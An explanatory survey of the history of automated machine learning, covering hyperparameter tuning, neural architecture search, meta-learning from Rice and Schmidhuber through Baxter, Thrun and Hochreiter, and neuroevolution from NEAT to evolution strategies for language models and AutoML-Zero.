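# The history of AutoML, neural architecture search and meta-learning, and what it implies for automating AI research

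## What people tried to automate in machine learning

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes choices an expert would otherwise make when building a machine-learning model. These include how to clean the data, what kind of model to use, how to structure it and which settings to train it with. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to automate parts of this work, mostly through hyperparameter optimization, neural architecture search and meta-learning. Building and improving models is a large part of what AI researchers do, so the results bear on how much of AI research machines can take over.

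### One image classifier and the choices behind it

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts small photographs into ten kinds: cats, ships, lorries and so on. She has 60,000 photographs, each with its correct label. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.)

Before training a model, someone has to turn a goal into a problem a computer can work on. For an image classifier, this includes deciding which ten kinds of object it should recognize and whether calling a cat a dog is a worse mistake than calling it a ship. *Automated Deep Learning*, a 2022 survey by Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, lists this step, problem formulation, as the first stage, ahead of data engineering, model development, deployment and maintenance. The survey's map of research into automating each stage labels problem formulation "Unexplored area".

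Next, she prepares the data by cropping the photographs to one size, rescaling the pixel values, removing photographs with obviously wrong labels, and perhaps adding mirrored or shifted copies for more variety (augmentation). Each step involves a decision that affects the result, and *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats these decisions as settings to tune like any others, with the same pitfalls.

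Then she picks a type of model. For a table of customer records she might choose decision trees; for photographs she will probably choose a neural network, which passes the pixels through layers of simple arithmetic. A network needs an architecture, which specifies the number of layers, the operation each performs, how wide each is, and which layers feed which others. It also needs a learning rule, the procedure for correcting its mistakes. This is usually gradient descent, which works out which direction to change each adjustable number in the network to reduce the error, then moves each number a little that way. The learning rate controls how far the numbers move. She must set it too, along with the number of photographs per step, the number of passes through the data and the strength of any penalty on complicated solutions.

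The adjustable numbers inside a network are its weights. Settings that the practitioner fixes before training starts, such as the learning rate, are hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes hyperparameters as an input of the learning algorithm and weights as its output. A modern network may have millions of weights and only a few dozen hyperparameters. Training already sets the weights automatically, and AutoML aims to do the same for the hyperparameters.

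The choices also interact, so it is hard to tell afterwards which of them improved the result. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, a better learning-rate schedule or better data augmentation improves accuracy substantially. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter wrote in *Neural Architecture Search* (2019) that such changes could conceivably have improved published results more than the architectures found by automated search.

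### Training, validation and test data

She splits her photographs into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. She fits the weights on the training set. A big enough network can memorise its training photographs, so its score on them is a poor guide to how well it will do on new ones. She therefore compares her candidate networks on the validation set. She uses the test set only once, after she has made every choice, to measure how well the chosen network does on new photographs.

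The winning configuration's validation score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the winner was chosen for having a high score. Bischl and colleagues explain this with a classifier that ignores its data and guesses between two labels at random. Its true error rate is 50% whatever its settings, but each setting gets a slightly different validation score by luck, and tuning selects the setting with the best score. With 100 validation examples, one such guesser will usually score within about five points of 50% accuracy, but the best of 100 independent guessers will score around 62 or 63% (by simple arithmetic). With 10,000 examples, the best of 100 would score only a little over 51%. The inflation therefore grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the size of the validation set.

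An inflated score does not have to mean a bad choice. If luck lifts all the leading candidates by similar amounts, their order survives and the best one still wins. The harm comes when luck changes the order. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often that happens by going back over seven public collections of tuning results, mostly on tables of data and not on photographs. For each run they took the setting that finished with the best validation score and asked whether an earlier leader had done better on test data. In about 60% of runs none had. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried, so the tuning did damage. (These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had almost nothing to gain, an improvement below 0.001 on measures such as accuracy that run from 0 to 1.)

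The rate varied widely around these averages. One collection showed almost no such errors, while in two others they occurred in more than half of the runs. They were more likely with small datasets, with longer searches (up to a plateau) and with a single validation split. Cross-validation helps by dividing the data into, say, five parts, using each part once as the validation set and averaging the five scores, but it takes five times as much training.

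Separating model selection from assessment more strictly makes the reported performance more reliable, but it doesn't improve the model. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, describes an inner loop that selects settings and an outer loop that assesses the result on data not used for selection. Only the outer loop's results go into the final report.

A whole research field can also slowly overfit to a public test set when hundreds of papers compete on it and only the winners attract attention. But Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, in which Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting despite heavy reuse of the public test data.

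### The nested problem

Put in words, the person with the photographs wants the candidate whose validation loss is lowest after its weights have been fitted to the training data. (Loss is a number that measures error; lower is better.) White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write this for architectures as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

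Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of candidate architectures and $a$ is one of them. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $w^*(a)$ that minimize the training loss for a fixed $a$. The left-hand part compares architectures by their validation loss after training. If $a$ instead stands for learning rates and other settings, the same formula describes hyperparameter optimization.

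Bischl and colleagues give two reasons for choosing settings in an outer search and fitting weights in an inner one, rather than searching over both together using only the training data. Fitting weights is often much easier when the settings are fixed. The outer search also optimises for performance on unseen data, which makes the result less prone to overfitting, whereas selecting on training loss alone would tend to favour the candidate that memorises best.

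The outer problem is harder, even though it involves far fewer numbers. In the inner problem, gradient descent gets a direction for every weight at each step, and a step may take a fraction of a second. The outer problem usually has no gradient or formula to use, so one has to train an architecture to find out how good it is. Even then, the score is noisy. Training starts from random weights and shows the photographs in random order, so a second run with a different seed (the number that fixes those random choices) will give a slightly different score.

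If training her classifier takes three hours on one graphics processor, then trying 1,000 candidates takes 3,000 hours, or 125 days. Published searches have used far more computation. According to Elsken and colleagues, methods that train each candidate from scratch need on the order of thousands of GPU-days. Much of the later work on architecture search is an attempt to reduce that amount.

### What a search consists of

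Elsken and colleagues describe a search by three components, and most of the field has adopted their scheme.

People define the search space, which is the set of candidates that the search can return, so the search cannot find anything they left out. White and colleagues give typical sizes from a few thousand architectures to more than $10^{20}$. They describe a trade-off between small spaces with many hand-picked decisions, where good architectures are easy to find, and large spaces built from primitive parts, which take longer to search but can yield something new. Most popular spaces borrow heavily from networks that people had already found to work well, so evaluating a claim that a machine discovered an architecture requires checking how much of the design people had built into the space.

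The search strategy is the rule for deciding which candidate to try next. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, alters the better ones and discards others. Bayesian optimization fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to guess which candidates might score well. Other strategies use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards to propose better architectures, or make the choice continuous so that gradient descent can optimize it. Every strategy has to divide its computation between refining promising candidates and exploring untried ones.

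Performance estimation is the way the search scores a candidate. Full training is the most faithful method but takes the most compute. A proxy task, such as a smaller dataset, a smaller network or a shorter training run, takes less. So does weight sharing, which scores many architectures with one common set of weights instead of training each from scratch. A rough estimate can be far from the true performance and still be useful if it ranks the candidates correctly. Elsken and colleagues warn that the ranking can change dramatically when the approximation differs too much from full training. The three-way division also has limits. White and colleagues point out that methods relying on a single shared set of weights tie strategy and estimation so closely that one cannot replace either alone.

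The simplest strategy worth taking seriously is random search, which draws candidates from the search space at random, scores them and keeps the best. The obvious alternative is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values per setting. With five values for each of eight settings, that takes 390,625 training runs. Random search can do better when only a few of the settings matter much, which is often the case. Bischl and colleagues give an example with two settings, only one of which has any influence. A grid of nine runs tests only three different values of that setting, while nine random draws test nine.

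Random search learns nothing from its earlier results, which makes it the natural baseline for cleverer search strategies. If both use the same search space, budget and scoring method, the difference between their scores shows how much the cleverer strategy contributed. If almost any random draw from a space performs well, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space.

### Hyperparameter optimization, architecture search and meta-learning

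Hyperparameter optimization chooses settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of regularization (the penalty on complicated solutions). Neural architecture search, or NAS, chooses a network's layers and operations and how they connect. Some researchers treat an architecture as another group of hyperparameters, which is formally valid. In practice the two problems differ, because a learning rate is a single number that can be varied on its own, while an architecture is a graph in which one choice can determine whether another choice exists. NAS also has methods that exploit this structure, such as weight sharing.

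Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses experience of many tasks to learn new tasks better or faster. Suppose the person with the photographs had 500 small sorting problems instead of one large one: birds, leaves, coins, each with a handful of examples. She might look for starting weights from which a few steps of training are enough for problem number 501. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as two loops, an inner one over the examples of one task and an outer one over the set of tasks. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

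$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega), \omega, D_i^{\text{val}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}^{\text{task}}\big(\theta, \omega, D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

There are $M$ tasks, each with its own training data and validation data. The weights for task $i$ are $\theta_i$, and $\omega$ stands for whatever the tasks have in common about how to learn, such as the starting weights, the learning rule or the loss function. With $M = 1$, this is the same nested problem as before. *A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2017) treats both problems in a single framework, in which the outer variables are hyperparameters in one setting and the parameters of a meta-learner in the other. Overfitting can happen in both. Knowledge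 drawn from a small number of tasks may suit those tasks and fail on new ones, which Hospedales and colleagues call relatively common.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Hospedales and colleagues acknowledge that "meta-learning" has been used inconsistently, and that a broad definition would include even random search over hyperparameters. Here, AutoML is the umbrella term, NAS means a search over architectures, and meta-learning means learning across tasks unless a source uses it differently.

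Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced meta-learning to the literature in 1987, and by 1989 researchers were using genetic algorithms to propose network architectures. Systematic methods for tuning hyperparameters developed over the following decades. Dong and colleagues date the modern AutoML era from the 2013 release of Auto-WEKA, a tool that picks a learning algorithm and its settings together. Architecture search stayed a specialist interest until late 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search method based on reinforcement learning. White and colleagues cite a 2021 count by Deng and Lindauer that found more than 1,000 new papers on the subject in two years.

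### Different evidence for different questions

Early theory and small experiments show whether an idea can work, but they provide little evidence about whether it will work on problems of practical interest. Large demonstrations show whether it works on a particular problem with a particular budget, often a very large one. But when a search produces a record-breaking network, the record may be due to the search space, the training tricks or the number of tries rather than the search method. Testing whether a method beats a fair baseline requires a controlled comparison that uses the same search space, budget and training procedure for both, with several random seeds each.

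A method's benchmark results don't determine whether people use it. A searched design can win on a benchmark and go unused because it runs slowly on real hardware, or it can spread widely because a big company released good code for it. Competitions test whole tools under rules that the toolmakers did not write, and user surveys record what practitioners say they do. Public claims can also be checked against what happened, if they included a prediction definite enough to be wrong. The newest evidence comes from experiments that compare language-model agents (language models that write and run code, read the results and decide the next step) with the older search methods, to see whether an agent finds anything that a plain search with the same budget would have missed.

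## Learning to learn before deep learning

In the 1970s John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, gave a general form to a choice that programmers face all the time: which of several algorithms to use on the problem at hand. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, started from a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure $p(a, x)$ of how well algorithm $a$ does on problem $x$. Problems are usually too big to compare directly, so one describes each by a few features $f(x)$ that are cheap to compute. A selector $S$ maps those features to an algorithm, and a good selector makes

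$$p\big(S(f(x)),\, x\big)$$

as high as possible across the problems one expects to meet.

### Predicting the best algorithm from a dataset

In machine learning, the problem $x$ is a dataset, and the algorithms are decision trees, neural networks and so on. According to Smith-Miles (2008), in *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*, researchers first recognized in the early 1990s that a program could learn the selector from examples. To do this, they run every algorithm on a collection of datasets and record which does best on each, along with features of the dataset such as the number of rows, columns and classes and how strongly the columns correlate. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict the best algorithm from those features.

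Two European research projects tried to predict which algorithms would suit a given dataset. STATLOG, in the early 1990s, compared statistical, neural and rule-based classifiers, found that none was best overall, and derived rules for when each was worth trying. METAL, around 2000, gave users a ranked list of algorithms. Its researchers also added a new kind of dataset feature, the score that a very simple, fast algorithm gets on the data.

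The selector had little to learn from, because each dataset, however large, gave it only one training example, and these projects had dozens of datasets. A ranking also only reduces the work, since someone still has to train the top few algorithms to find the best. As late as 2008, Smith-Miles found that researchers had done little to extend the idea beyond classification. Algorithm selection did greatly improve combinatorial search (scheduling, for example), where one solver may finish in seconds and another may run for hours.

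### What the no-free-lunch theorems say

Nobody would need a selector if one algorithm performed best on every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, in a certain sense, no search algorithm can even outperform the others on average.

Their setting is a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem $f$ assigns a score to every candidate. A search algorithm $a$ looks at the candidates it has tried and their scores, then picks one it has not tried. After $m$ tries it has a sequence of scores, $d_m^y$. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

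$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over every possible $f$. Any measure that depends only on the sequence of scores, such as the best score so far, therefore has the same average for every algorithm. Random search does as well as evolutionary search, and an algorithm that always walks downhill finds peaks as well as one that walks uphill.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three configurations, A, B and C, and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible problems. One searcher always tries A and then B. Another tries A, then B if A worked and C if A failed. Both find a working configuration within two tries on six of the eight problems. Seeing A fail doesn't help a searcher choose between B and C, because each works in two of the four problems where A fails.

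The theorem gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores, and nearly all of those look like random noise. Real problems are more regular. A network that trains well with a learning rate of 0.010 will usually train well with 0.011, so one result carries information about its neighbours. If some problems are likelier than others, one algorithm can beat another on average. Wolpert and Macready note that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the probability distribution over the problems it meets. Their later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, draws the practical lesson that a search has to exploit knowledge of the specific problem to do better than random.

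Validation also depends on such knowledge. Finadium's *“No Free Lunch” algos* summarizes a later paper by Wolpert, according to which, without some assumption about the problems, picking the model with the *worst* cross-validation score works as well as picking the one with the best. Anyone who tunes a model assumes that real problems are more orderly than that, and the assumption usually holds. The theorems do not measure how much order real problems have, so they cannot settle how far automated search will go on them. They do undercut any claim that a search method is good in general because it did well on a few test problems, an inference Wolpert and Macready warn against.

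### Related tasks and the examples they save

One way to get the missing knowledge is to learn it from earlier tasks. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions about which solutions to consider. If the set of solutions is too small, it may not contain a good one, and if it is too large, the learner needs a great many examples to choose among them. Experts normally set this bias by hand. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, Baxter (2011) asked when a program could learn it.

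In Baxter's model, the learner samples many tasks from an environment of related tasks, sees some examples of each, and looks for a set of solutions that contains a good one for every task. Baxter proved that, under certain restrictions, a set that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment.

A second result concerns the number of examples. Suppose that the tasks share some preprocessing, such as a way of turning pixels into useful shapes, and that each task then needs only a small classifier on top. *Learning Model Bias* (2019), which Baxter wrote in the 1990s, bounds the number of examples needed per task, when learning $n$ tasks together, by

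$$O\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

$a$ is roughly the number of examples needed to learn one task once the shared preprocessing is in place, and $b$ is the number of extra examples needed to learn that preprocessing. With illustrative values of $a = 10$ and $b = 1{,}000$, a single task needs 1,010 examples. Ten tasks learned together need 110 each. A hundred need 20 each, and adding more tasks can't reduce the number below 10.

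The formula is an upper bound on the number of examples the learner needs, so the learner may need fewer. In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019), also from the 1990s, Baxter points out that without a matching lower bound, the formula can't establish that learning tasks together takes fewer examples than learning them separately. That paper recasts the model in terms of information and gets a firmer result of the same form. It also shows that a learner that already knows the true distribution of tasks gains nothing from seeing more of them.

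Sebastian Thrun, then at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the idea on photographs. He called the setting lifelong learning, because the learner faces a series of tasks and can reuse what it learned from earlier ones. *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, from the mid-1990s, describes an experiment in which the new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses in 100-by-100-pixel images. Some methods used only images of the shoe and the sunglasses. Others could also use 100 images of each of five other objects: a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a coke can and a book.

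The extra images could not serve as examples of shoes, so Thrun used them to learn what stays the same when an object turns or moves or the lighting changes. One method trained a network on pairs of images to judge whether both showed the same object, whatever the object was. Given a single photograph of the shoe, the network could then estimate whether a new image matched it. Another method learned a representation in which images of the same object lay close together. A third, explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN), used the network from the first method to estimate how the right answer changes as the pixels change, and trained a new network to fit those estimates.

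| Method | Uses the other five objects | Accuracy, 1 image of each | Accuracy, 20 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | no | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| Shepard's method (distance-weighted average) | no | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary neural network | no | 59.7% | 88.4% |
| One network trained on all tasks at once | yes | 62.1% | not available |
| Learned representation with Shepard's method | yes | 74.4% | 81.7% |
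| Learned comparison of pairs | yes | 75.2% | 87.3% |
| EBNN | yes | 74.8% | 90.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. With one image of each object, experience of other objects raised the scores of three of the four methods that used it by about 15 points. With 20 examples, the ordinary network had nearly caught up with EBNN and had overtaken the other two. Experience of other objects therefore helped most when data were scarcest, as Baxter's model would suggest. Thrun averaged the results over 100 runs, but all of them used the same pair of objects, and every object in the collection had a distinctive colour or size.

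He had also picked tasks that were obviously related. Thrun and O'Sullivan (1996), in *Discovering Structure in Multiple Learning Tasks*, noted that transfer beats ordinary learning when the tasks are appropriately related, and looked for ways for the program to work out which earlier tasks were relevant. In 1998 Thrun and Lorien Pratt collected much of this research in a book, *Learning to Learn*. It included a chapter by Baxter on the theory and one by Rich Caruana on multitask learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once.

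### Searching for the learning procedure itself

In Thrun's experiments a person still wrote the learning algorithm, and earlier tasks supplied it with better inputs or comparisons. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more ambitious approach in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987). It began with genetic programming, which is evolutionary search over computer programs. The rules for altering and combining the programs are normally fixed, but Schmidhuber applied genetic programming to those rules as well, then to the rules for changing them, and so on.

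The thesis is important for that construction, which gives a precise meaning to the idea of a program improving its own way of improving. The construction also shows why this takes so many trials: judging a rule for altering programs requires using it and seeing how good the resulting programs are. If, for illustration, a fair judgement takes 100 trials at each level, three nested levels take a million.

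A few years later Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier made the problem smaller by fixing the form of the learning procedure and searching only for some numbers inside it. Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991), in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, wrote the rule that changes a connection between two neurons as a function with adjustable parameters. In simplified form,

$$\Delta w_{ij} = F(x_i, x_j, w_{ij}; \theta)$$

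where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activities of the neurons at either end, and $\theta$ holds the parameters. The function uses only signals available at the connection, as a biological synapse would have to, and many neurons share the same function. That keeps $\theta$ small even when the network has many connections.

The researchers first pick a form for $F$ and starting values for $\theta$, using what they know about biology or existing learning rules. A network with fresh weights then tries to learn a task by applying the rule repeatedly, and the researchers measure its error at the end. Gradient descent or a genetic algorithm changes $\theta$ to reduce that error, and the process repeats with another fresh network. Because several tasks can contribute to the error, the search can favour a rule that works on all of them.

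In *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule*, Bengio, Bengio and colleagues (1997) describe experiments on a small circuit modelled on conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, on Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output, and on some classification tasks. They also analysed when a rule tuned on some tasks would work on others, the same question Baxter asked about hypothesis spaces. All of these tasks were small, and the search was limited to rules that the fixed form of $F$ could express. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) tried to loosen the second limit by letting genetic programming build the formula as well.

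### A network that learns with fixed weights

Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell dropped the explicit formula in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001). Instead they used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. They gave the network a sequence of examples from a function it had not seen. At each step it received a new input $x(j)$ and the correct answer to the *previous* input, $y(j-1)$, and had to predict $y(j)$. Since it did not yet have the current answer to copy, it had to work out the function from the examples so far to do well.

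Ordinary gradient descent trained the weights on many such sequences, each from a different function. The loss counted errors at every step, so training favored procedures that learn quickly. After training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network learned a new function only through changes in its internal state. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in their input.

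The first tests used Boolean functions of two inputs. There are 16, and the comparison of architectures left out the two hardest. Three set-ups with conventional recurrent networks failed. Their best reported result was a mean squared error of 0.21 after 20,000 passes through the training data, when always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reached 0.038 after 1,000 passes. Its memory cells can hold a value unchanged over many steps, so an early example need not fade before a later one arrives. Hochreiter and colleagues had predicted the LSTM's advantage from a theoretical argument that each example should influence the final answer equally, whatever its position in the sequence. They gave one result per set-up and did not report how much results varied between random seeds.

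The hardest test used quadratic functions of two inputs,

$$a x_1^2 + b x_2^2 + c x_1 x_2 + d x_1 + e x_2 + f$$

with random coefficients and outputs scaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The network had 5,373 weights and trained on 128 such functions for 25,000 passes. Afterwards it could approximate a new quadratic from 35 examples. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance.

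That comparison makes the network look a little better than it was. Someone who knew that the function was quadratic could find its six coefficients exactly from six well-chosen examples, by solving six linear equations. After 35 examples, the network's mean squared error could still be as high as 0.02, a typical error of about 0.14. But the network had to learn from the training functions that they were quadratic, and it built that regularity into a procedure for learning new ones, as a learner should be able to do according to Baxter's theory.

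The switch to gradient descent mattered because evolutionary methods had confined earlier work to small models. *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, a companion paper by Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, made the same case. A genetic algorithm has to test each change to a learning procedure by running it, which takes too many runs when there are thousands of parameters. Gradient descent uses each run to calculate a useful change to every parameter.

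Training still took a lot of computation. With up to 1,000 examples per function, training on quadratics involved as many as 3.2 billion presentations of an example (by multiplication), for functions that six numbers describe. A network for recognizing photographs may have millions of weights, and its tasks have no such short description. These experiments don't show that a learned procedure would work on problems that large, or that finding one would take fewer resources than having a person design it. Researchers returned to that question after 2016, with much larger computers and with learned optimizers, which are trained networks that update the weights of other networks.

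## Evolved networks and machine-discovered learning algorithms

Gradient descent can adjust the strength of a connection between two neurons, but it can't easily determine whether the connection should exist. From the late 1980s, researchers used evolutionary search to choose which connections a network should have, then to set the weights of large networks, and later to find the learning algorithm itself. Only some of them reported how many of their runs had failed, or whether a simpler search would have done as well.

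### Growing small networks with NEAT

In 1989, Geoffrey Miller, Peter Todd and Shailesh Hegde represented a network's connections as a table of ones and zeros. They used a genetic algorithm to alter and combine the tables, and scored each network by training it in the ordinary way. The table grows with the square of the number of neurons, so in 1990 Hiroaki Kitano instead evolved a short set of rewriting rules that generate a table.

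Combining two parent networks often produces a worse one. The parents may have the same hidden neurons in a different order, so a child that takes half from each can end up with two copies of one neuron and none of another. Around 2002, the leading evolutionary systems for pole balancing, a standard control task, still evolved only the weights of networks whose structure was fixed. Stanley and Miikkulainen noted in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies* that it was an open question whether evolving the structure would help.

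Their answer was NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), described in full in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. Every network in the first generation connects its inputs directly to its outputs, with no hidden neurons. A mutation can change a weight, connect two unconnected neurons, or split a connection by inserting a new neuron. The search therefore starts with few weights and keeps added ones only if the networks containing them survive selection.

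Each new connection gets an innovation number from a counter that the whole population shares, and its descendants keep that number. Two connections with the same number have the same origin, so crossover can line them up. If both parents have a connection, the child takes that connection's weight from one of them at random. The child takes unmatched connections from the parent with the better score.

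A new neuron often lowers the score at first, because the search has not yet tuned its weights. NEAT gives it time by dividing the population into species and dividing each network's score by the size of its species, so that no species can easily take over. Networks belong to the same species if the distance between them is below a threshold. The distance is

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

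Here $E$ is the number of unmatched connections that are newer than any in the other network, $D$ is the number of other unmatched connections, and $N$ is the number of connections in the larger network. $\overline{W}$ is the average difference in weight between matching connections, and the $c$'s are constants the researcher picks. Suppose one network has connections 1, 2, 3 and 5, and another has 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Then $D = 2$ (connections 3 and 4), $E = 1$ (connection 6) and $N = 5$. With $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, $c_3 = 0.4$ and an average weight difference of 0.5, the distance is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8.

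Stanley and Miikkulainen reported that NEAT beat the best fixed-structure method on a hard benchmark task. The networks were tiny by later standards, and building a large network one connection at a time would take an enormous number of mutations. HyperNEAT, from 2009, avoids this by describing the large network indirectly. The researcher gives every neuron a position, for example on a grid, and NEAT evolves a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. Running this small network on every pair of neurons sets the weights for a network of any size, and regular patterns such as symmetry are easy to produce because each weight depends on position.

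### Evolving the weights of large networks

By 2017 gradient descent had produced networks with millions of weights, and few people expected evolution to manage that many. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tried it at OpenAI on simulated robots and Atari video games. The network looks at the state of the game or the robot and picks an action. Let $F(\theta)$ be the total reward that a network with weights $\theta$ collects in one episode. An evolution strategy adds random noise $\epsilon$ to all the weights at once, runs the episode and uses the rewards to estimate which way to move:

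$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big]$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. In practice one draws $n$ noise vectors and averages. With a single weight, $\sigma = 0.1$ and noise of +1 and −1, rewards of 12 and 10 give an estimate of (12 − 10)/(2 × 0.1) = 10, which is simply the slope between the two points tried. The method needs no derivative of the game or the network, but it is still a way of following a gradient.

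Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many machines. If every machine has the seeds that generate the noise, each needs to send the others only one number, its reward. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and in 10 minutes on 1,440.

After an hour of training per game on 720 processors, the evolution strategy beat the published scores of A3C, a leading reinforcement-learning method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and did worse on the other 28. It used about as much computation as A3C but about three times as many frames of play. On six robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as many steps as TRPO, another reinforcement-learning method, to reach the same performance. The method was brittle with standard networks. In some games, adding noise to them produced only players that took the same action whatever was on the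 screen, and the researchers fixed this with a form of normalization. The published table also includes older results from HyperNEAT, which scored higher than the evolution strategy on at least 20 of the games.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) dropped the gradient estimate. Its genetic algorithm keeps 1,000 networks, each with over four million weights, and selects the highest scorers as parents. Each child is a copy of one parent with random noise added. The algorithm doesn't use crossover, and it carries the best network over unchanged. The researchers tested it on 13 Atari games and, unusually, compared it with random search given about the same number of frames. The table shows six of the games; higher (or less negative) scores are better. DQN is a well-known reinforcement-learning method from 2015.

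| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 |

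Over all 13 games, the genetic algorithm did about as well as DQN, A3C and the evolution strategy. On Skiing it had the best score its developers knew of, but random search also beat the other three methods there, so much of that win came from how easy it is to find a decent Skiing player at random. Random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13, by a statistically significant margin on nine, so selection did help.

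The comparison with reinforcement learning is rougher. DQN had 200 million frames per game, while the genetic algorithm had a billion. Such and colleagues used the original DQN although better versions existed, and they had too few runs to say which method was better on a given game. On the humanoid walking task, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and performed slightly worse.

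### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues, a team led from Cognizant AI Lab, used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters. At each step they made 30 noisy copies of the model, scored each copy's answers and moved the weights towards the better copies. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of fine-tuning, instead samples many answers from one model and reinforces the tokens in the good ones. The team tested their method on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

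A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 31.2% of the puzzles before fine-tuning, 55.1% after the best reinforcement-learning run and 66.8% after evolution. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the figures were 0.1%, 0.5% and 14.4%. Evolution scored higher on all seven models using the same fixed settings, even though the researchers searched a small grid of settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. The margins are large, but the results cover only one kind of puzzle and were reported by the researchers proposing the method.

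Qiu's method used only thirty copies of a language model to find a direction among billions of weights, while earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more on much smaller networks. Salimans and colleagues had already pointed out that the number of weights can be a poor measure of difficulty. Giving a model two copies of every input, for example, doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. The language models had also learned a great deal through gradient descent before evolution started, so Qiu's results are evidence about improving a trained model and provide little evidence about evolving one from scratch.

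Later papers have also used the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it because the reward depends on how the model's answer relates to a separate statement about whether the model knows it, which makes training on individual examples awkward. *ESSAM* (2026) aims to improve mathematical reasoning by combining the method with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still perform well when changed slightly.

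### Evolving a complete learning program

All of these searches used a learning or search procedure that people had written. Schmidhuber and the Bengios had used genetic programming to search for the procedure itself. Classic genetic programming represents a program as a tree, replaces branches at random and swaps branches between trees. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used lists of instructions instead of trees and asked whether evolution could find a whole machine-learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations.

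An AutoML-Zero program has three functions. Setup runs once and can set starting values, Predict reads an example and writes a prediction, and Learn reads the correct label and can change anything in memory. Each instruction performs one operation, such as multiplying a vector by a number, on specified places in a small memory. AutoML-Zero allows 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, and leaves out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

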